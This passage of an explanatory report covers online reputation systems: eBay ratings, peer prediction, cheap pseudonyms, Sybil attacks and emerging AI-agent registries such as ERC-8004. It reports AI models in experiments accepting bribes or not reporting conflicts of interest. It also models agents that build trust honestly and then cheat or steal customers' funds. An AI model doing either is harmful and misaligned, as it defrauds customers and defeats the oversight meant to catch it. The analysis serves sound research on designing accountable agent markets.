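Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the models in the bribery game, reported the matter in 63% of trials with the job hint and 11% with the irrelevant remark. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model in the same line as GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 89% and 0%. Responses varied much more when the auditor's own boss hinted at a promotion. The three GPT-6 models reported the promotion hint in 72% of trials on average, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Wang notes that professional rules clearly treat a client's job offer as a threat to independence but leave more to the auditor's judgment when a boss hints at promotion.

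The auditing agents had less reason to give in than the leaders in the bribery game, because the job would have gone to the human auditor. They also had a professional code to apply and could refer the matter upwards. Baltaji and Varshney's leaders were told to maximise their own earnings, were allowed to accept payments and had nobody to report the payments to. Repeating the bribery experiment with a rule against payments and an independent reviewer would show how much of the leniency came from the models and how much from the rules of the game.

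## Online markets and agent registries: reputation when identities are cheap

Most online markets leave it to their users to judge traders. On eBay, a buyer pays a stranger before seeing the goods and relies largely on ratings from earlier buyers. Economists have studied eBay's ratings for longer than any other online reputation system, and their work shows what a good reputation is worth and how ratings go wrong.

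### What a good name is worth

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards, who sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual identity and the other under new identities that he also ran. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots sold under the established identity, by 8.1% of the selling price. Because the seller and the goods were the same, the gap can be attributed to reputation, although one postcard dealer may not be typical.

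The gap also shows how much a seller loses by abandoning a name. At 8.1%, a new seller of $20 lots gives up about $1.62 per sale. If the discount lasts for 50 sales, starting again costs about $81. That is enough to deter a seller from keeping one buyer's $20 and sending nothing, but not from doing the same to five buyers at once for $100.

A bad record had less effect on prices than having no record. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) reported in a working version of the study that one or two negative ratings did not affect the prices new identities could get. Buyers may have been discounting newcomers so heavily that they learned little more from a complaint. Two other early studies found that negative comments did lower prices, at least for some products.

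### Why buyers keep quiet

Buyers and sellers on eBay originally rated each other, so a buyer who complained could expect a complaint in return. The site's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had to urge users to leave negative ratings when sellers deserved them.

Even if every posted rating is honest, ratings can understate cheating when cheated buyers are less likely than satisfied ones to leave them. Suppose a seller cheats one buyer in ten. If 60% of satisfied buyers leave a positive rating and 30% of cheated buyers leave a negative one, a thousand sales produce 540 positive ratings and 30 negative ones. About 5% of the seller's ratings are then negative, half the true rate of cheating.

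In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) tested remedies in laboratory markets and found that changing how buyers and sellers give each other feedback could make ratings more accurate. Trust and the gains from trade then rose as well. One such change is to hide both ratings until both sides have submitted them, so that neither side can base its rating on the other's.

In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that buyers' ratings of sellers then improved, especially for sellers with poor earlier ratings, and that sellers were no more likely to leave the site. They concluded that sellers had started to behave better because buyers could now complain without getting a negative rating in return.

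### Paying for truthful feedback

A platform can also pay buyers to report, but a flat payment rewards a careless or false report as much as an honest one. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays each buyer according to how well their report predicts another buyer's report on the same seller, so the platform never needs to find out what happened.

Suppose that 80% of sellers are reliable and satisfy 90% of their buyers, while the rest satisfy 40%. A satisfied buyer should then expect another customer of the same seller to be satisfied with probability 85%, and a dissatisfied buyer should expect this with probability 60%. If the platform paid one credit whenever two reports matched, a dissatisfied buyer would expect to earn more by claiming to be satisfied, because the other customer probably was.

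The platform can fix this by paying more for agreement on the rarer answer. In a simplified scheme, each buyer earns 1 credit if both report satisfaction, 3 if both report dissatisfaction, and nothing if their reports differ. The table below gives a buyer's expected credits if the other buyer is honest.

| Buyer's real experience | Reports "satisfied" | Reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.85 | 0.45 |
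| Dissatisfied | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Honesty is the best choice in both cases, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. A dissatisfied buyer gains 0.6 credits by telling the truth. If retaliation would cost that buyer $3, a credit has to be worth at least $5 to offset the loss.

The scheme has other equilibria, though. If all buyers always report dissatisfaction, each earns 3 credits, compared with an average of 0.92 for honest reports. The platform also needs good estimates of how often sellers satisfy their buyers. And one person with two accounts can collect the credits by submitting matching reports from both.

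### The price of a new name

A seller with a ruined record can also register again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how this affects cooperation. Their traders meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the law merchant model. Everyone can look up the full history of any name. That is more information than the judge in the law merchant model gives a trader who pays for a query.

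This record is enough to support honest trade when names are permanent. But a trader who can change names freely can cheat under a new name in every round and collect 2 points each time, instead of the 1 that an honest trade brings.

Now suppose each new name costs a fee *F*, and each trader has an 80% chance of staying for another round. A trader who cheats gains 1 point now but, if they stay, has to buy a new name in the next round. The expected cost of replacing the name is 0.8*F*, so cheating brings no net gain if *F* is at least 1.25 points. With a fee of 1.25, an honest trader stays for five rounds on average and earns 5 points, or 3.75 after the fee. But someone who wants to make only one trade would pay 1.25 points to earn 1, so they stay away.

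Differences in wealth make the fee harder to set. If money matters to rich traders only a hundredth as much as to poor ones, a fee of 125 is needed to deter the rich from cheating, but a poor trader would not pay that much for 5 points of trade.

Without a fee, established traders can discourage name changes by treating newcomers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's main equilibrium, a newcomer cooperates with an established trader, who sometimes cheats in return. The newcomer has to accept this to earn a good reputation, and won't want to repeat it under a new name. In a large community where a fifth of the traders leave each round, established traders must cheat newcomers about 69% of the time to make changing names unprofitable. This lowers the average payoff from 1 point per round to 0.89.

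Trusting newcomers until somebody cheats would avoid this loss if nobody made mistakes. But in a community of a thousand traders who each err in 1% of rounds, almost every round contains an apparent cheat. Friedman and Resnick proved that in large communities with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than making newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built a reputation. They found the same practice among people who traded playing cards online, who expected a partner without a reputation to send their card first. The discount on the postcard dealer's new identities may be another example.

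Friedman and Resnick propose a name that each person can obtain only once per market. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and signs the name without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that Friedman and Resnick compare to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary knows that a person has a name in that market but not which one. Traders stay anonymous but can't escape their records by taking a new name. Other traders can treat anyone without such a name as a probable cheat.

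### Accounts that vouch for one another

When accounts are easy to create, one person can also pose as many people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Someone with 20 accounts can use each one to praise the other 19, which produces 380 positive ratings without a real sale.

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful formula for combining ratings can resist false accounts if it treats all accounts alike. To see why, suppose an attacker creates a false double of every account and has the doubles rate one another exactly as the real accounts did. The two sets of ratings have the same pattern, so the formula gives the double of the most trusted account the same score as the original.

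A reader can avoid this problem by starting from a few accounts they already trust and counting only ratings that trace back to them. Praise among false accounts then has no effect unless a trusted account vouches for one of them. But this method also excludes honest newcomers whom nobody knows.

### Can an AI agent have a reputation?

Anyone who can start one AI agent can usually start a thousand. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that this ease of copying is only part of the problem, and that reputation is the wrong tool for governing language-model agents. They say reputation works only if its holder persists, keeps behaving in roughly the same way and loses something when the reputation falls. People largely meet these conditions because each person has one body, remembers being shunned and dislikes it.

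An agent's name refers to a set of replaceable parts: a model, a prompt, tools and stored memory. An owner can earn good ratings with a reliable model, then switch to a cheaper one or change the prompt while keeping the name. An owner can also delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical one. A competitor can imitate a trusted agent closely enough to benefit from its reputation. Agents also work fast, so one could complete hundreds of small jobs honestly in a few hours and then cheat on a large one, much like the patient cheat in Perret and colleagues' model.

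Hu and colleagues also argue that punishment can't deter an agent, because its model doesn't learn from what happens after training and its owner can erase any memory of the penalty. This part of their argument is weaker. Deterrence requires an agent's choices to depend on expected consequences, which is possible without feelings or lasting changes to the model. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, several models gave when a good reputation was valuable and stopped when it was nearly worthless. RepuNet had a similar success, but Hu and colleagues point out that its agents kept the same names and configurations and faced no attackers. Given that reply, the dispute depends more on whether agents remain stable than on whether they can suffer.

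One proposal is to tie an agent's name to its configuration cryptographically, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. Copies could then be an advantage, because everyone's experience with a configuration would help predict how the next copy will behave. But memory changes with nearly every job, and developers update models often, so if every change counts, honest agents will lack an established reputation most of the time. The rule could exempt small changes, but a dishonest owner would then look for one that significantly changes the agent's behavior.

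A good reputation can tempt an agent to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts business, which makes its name more valuable but also gives it more to steal. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of customers' money per round, keeps a 2% fee and has a 98% chance of another round. If it steals the money, it gains $980 more than the $20 fee, but it loses the fee in every later round. It can expect 49 later rounds, so it loses $980 in future fees and only breaks even.

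That calculation assumes the agent can never return. If it can come back at once under a new name and attract half as much business, stealing costs it only $490 in lost fees. A deposit of at least $490, which the agent forfeits if it steals, would remove the gain. Gatta and colleagues caution that deposits also make honest work more expensive and can change how much effort an agent puts into it. Someone must also decide when to seize the deposit.

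Reputation can instead belong to the person or firm that runs the agent, who remains when the model is replaced, chooses the configuration and has assets to lose. If a firm runs ten of these agents under its own name, one theft brings in $980 and puts $9,800 of future fees at risk. The firm could still rob all its customers on the same day, and its reputation would deter that no better than a single agent's reputation deters a single theft. Legal liability can help deter it, because a court can take more from the firm than its future business.

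Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators are known. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may be blamed for something they hardly controlled. Some agents may have no responsible owner, such as abandoned programs that keep running or agents that other agents started. These gaps in liability are real, but customers and marketplaces can refuse to deal with an agent unless somebody answers for it. Markets that are deliberately open to anonymous agents are a harder case, and developers are already building them.

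### Names and records for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving each agent an identifier that its owner controls with cryptographic keys and can use on any platform. The agent's record would consist of signed credentials. After a sale, for example, a marketplace could sign a statement that the agent had delivered. The agent would keep the statement and show it to later customers, who could check the signature and decide whether they trusted the marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues also want transactions that outsiders can audit, and regulators who can revoke credentials and exclude agents that break the rules.

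A signature prevents forgery, but the agent holds its own credentials, so it can show 50 successful sales and leave out the failures unless the marketplace publishes those too. The identifiers aren't necessarily permanent either. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a persistent type for high-value agents and another type, which anyone can create without registering, for disposable agents.

A public registry removes the agent's control over what customers see. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries for Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a database that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can quietly alter old entries. The first registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing its services. The second collects ratings, and the third is meant to hold the results of independent checks on the agent's work. A checker might, for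 instance, rerun the job and risk losing a deposit if it reports falsely.

The rules on who may rate an agent have loosened. In the first draft, an agent had to authorise each customer's feedback when it accepted the job. A later draft published by Ethereum kept this rule but conceded that false accounts could still inflate ratings. The version now in use has no such rule, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), and any account can rate an agent except one registered as that agent's owner or operator. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible in the registry, marked as withdrawn.

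*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a related proposal, puts an evaluator between customer and agent. The customer pays into an account that neither side controls, the agent submits its work, and the evaluator decides whether the job is complete. Unlike the merchants' judge, the evaluator can withhold payment. But an evaluator who takes bribes could do as much damage as the lenient leaders in Baltaji and Varshney's games.

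| System | What it records | Who may write to it | Who verifies the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | Ratings and comments on trades | The buyer and seller | Nobody independent; the traders judge each other |
| Signed credentials | Statements such as "completed this sale" | Whoever issues the credential | The issuer, if anyone |
| ERC-8004 identities | The agent's number, owner and description | The agent's owner or operators | Nobody |
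| ERC-8004 ratings | Numbers, labels and optional links to evidence | Any account except the agent's owner or operators | Nobody |
| ERC-8004 validation | Results of checks | A validator that the agent's side has asked | The validator |
| ERC-8183 | The payment and the state of the job | Customer, agent and evaluator | The evaluator |

Under the later ERC-8004 draft, the agent's owner or operator chooses the validator, as a company chooses its auditor, so a customer has to consider who the validator is as well as what it found.

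ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, so an owner can sell an agent's name along with its ratings. This gives an owner who is about to leave the market a reason to stay honest, because a good record sells for more. But it also lets someone who plans to cheat buy a good record.

### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

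| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
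| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registered agents were placeholders. The validation registry, the only one of the three designed to check work, had not been launched on any of these blockchains.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts' funding could be traced to the same original source. This can catch innocent people, because one account may fund wallets for many users. But other evidence points to automation. In the largest groups, reviewers gave long series of agents the same scores and labels, and one account on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

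The ratings would be hard to use even if they were all honest. The registry accepts almost any number, and reviewers have entered marks out of 5, marks out of 100, response times and revenues in dollars. A reader could use a list of response times and payments as a neutral record, but averaging them with the marks gives a meaningless number. The average is also easy to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

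Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average more slowly by adding perfect scores. Raising an agent with ten ratings from an average of 40 to 90 takes 50 ratings of 100, which cost about 14 cents on Base. Attackers usually need far fewer because most agents have so few ratings, and for the median agent, one perfect score was enough to reach 90.

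So far, little money is at stake. On Base, the median agent to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute payments had received about 70 cents, though that is still 259 times the cost of the rating. They didn't establish whether false ratings had cost any customer money. The incentive to cheat will grow if agents start to handle larger sums.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and proof that the reviewer paid for a job. Payment alone is weak evidence that a review is genuine, because an owner can pay their own agent from a second account and get the money back. Faking sales becomes expensive only if some of the money goes to somebody else. If a marketplace takes a 5% commission, for example, 100 fake sales of $10 each cost the owner $50 instead of 27 cents.

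They also recommend limiting the combined influence of all accounts funded from the same source. An attacker who knows this rule can fund each account separately, so the limit would work better if it applied to each verified person or firm. Someone would then have to check reviewers' identities, as Friedman and Resnick's intermediary does, though reviewers could still stay anonymous to the public.
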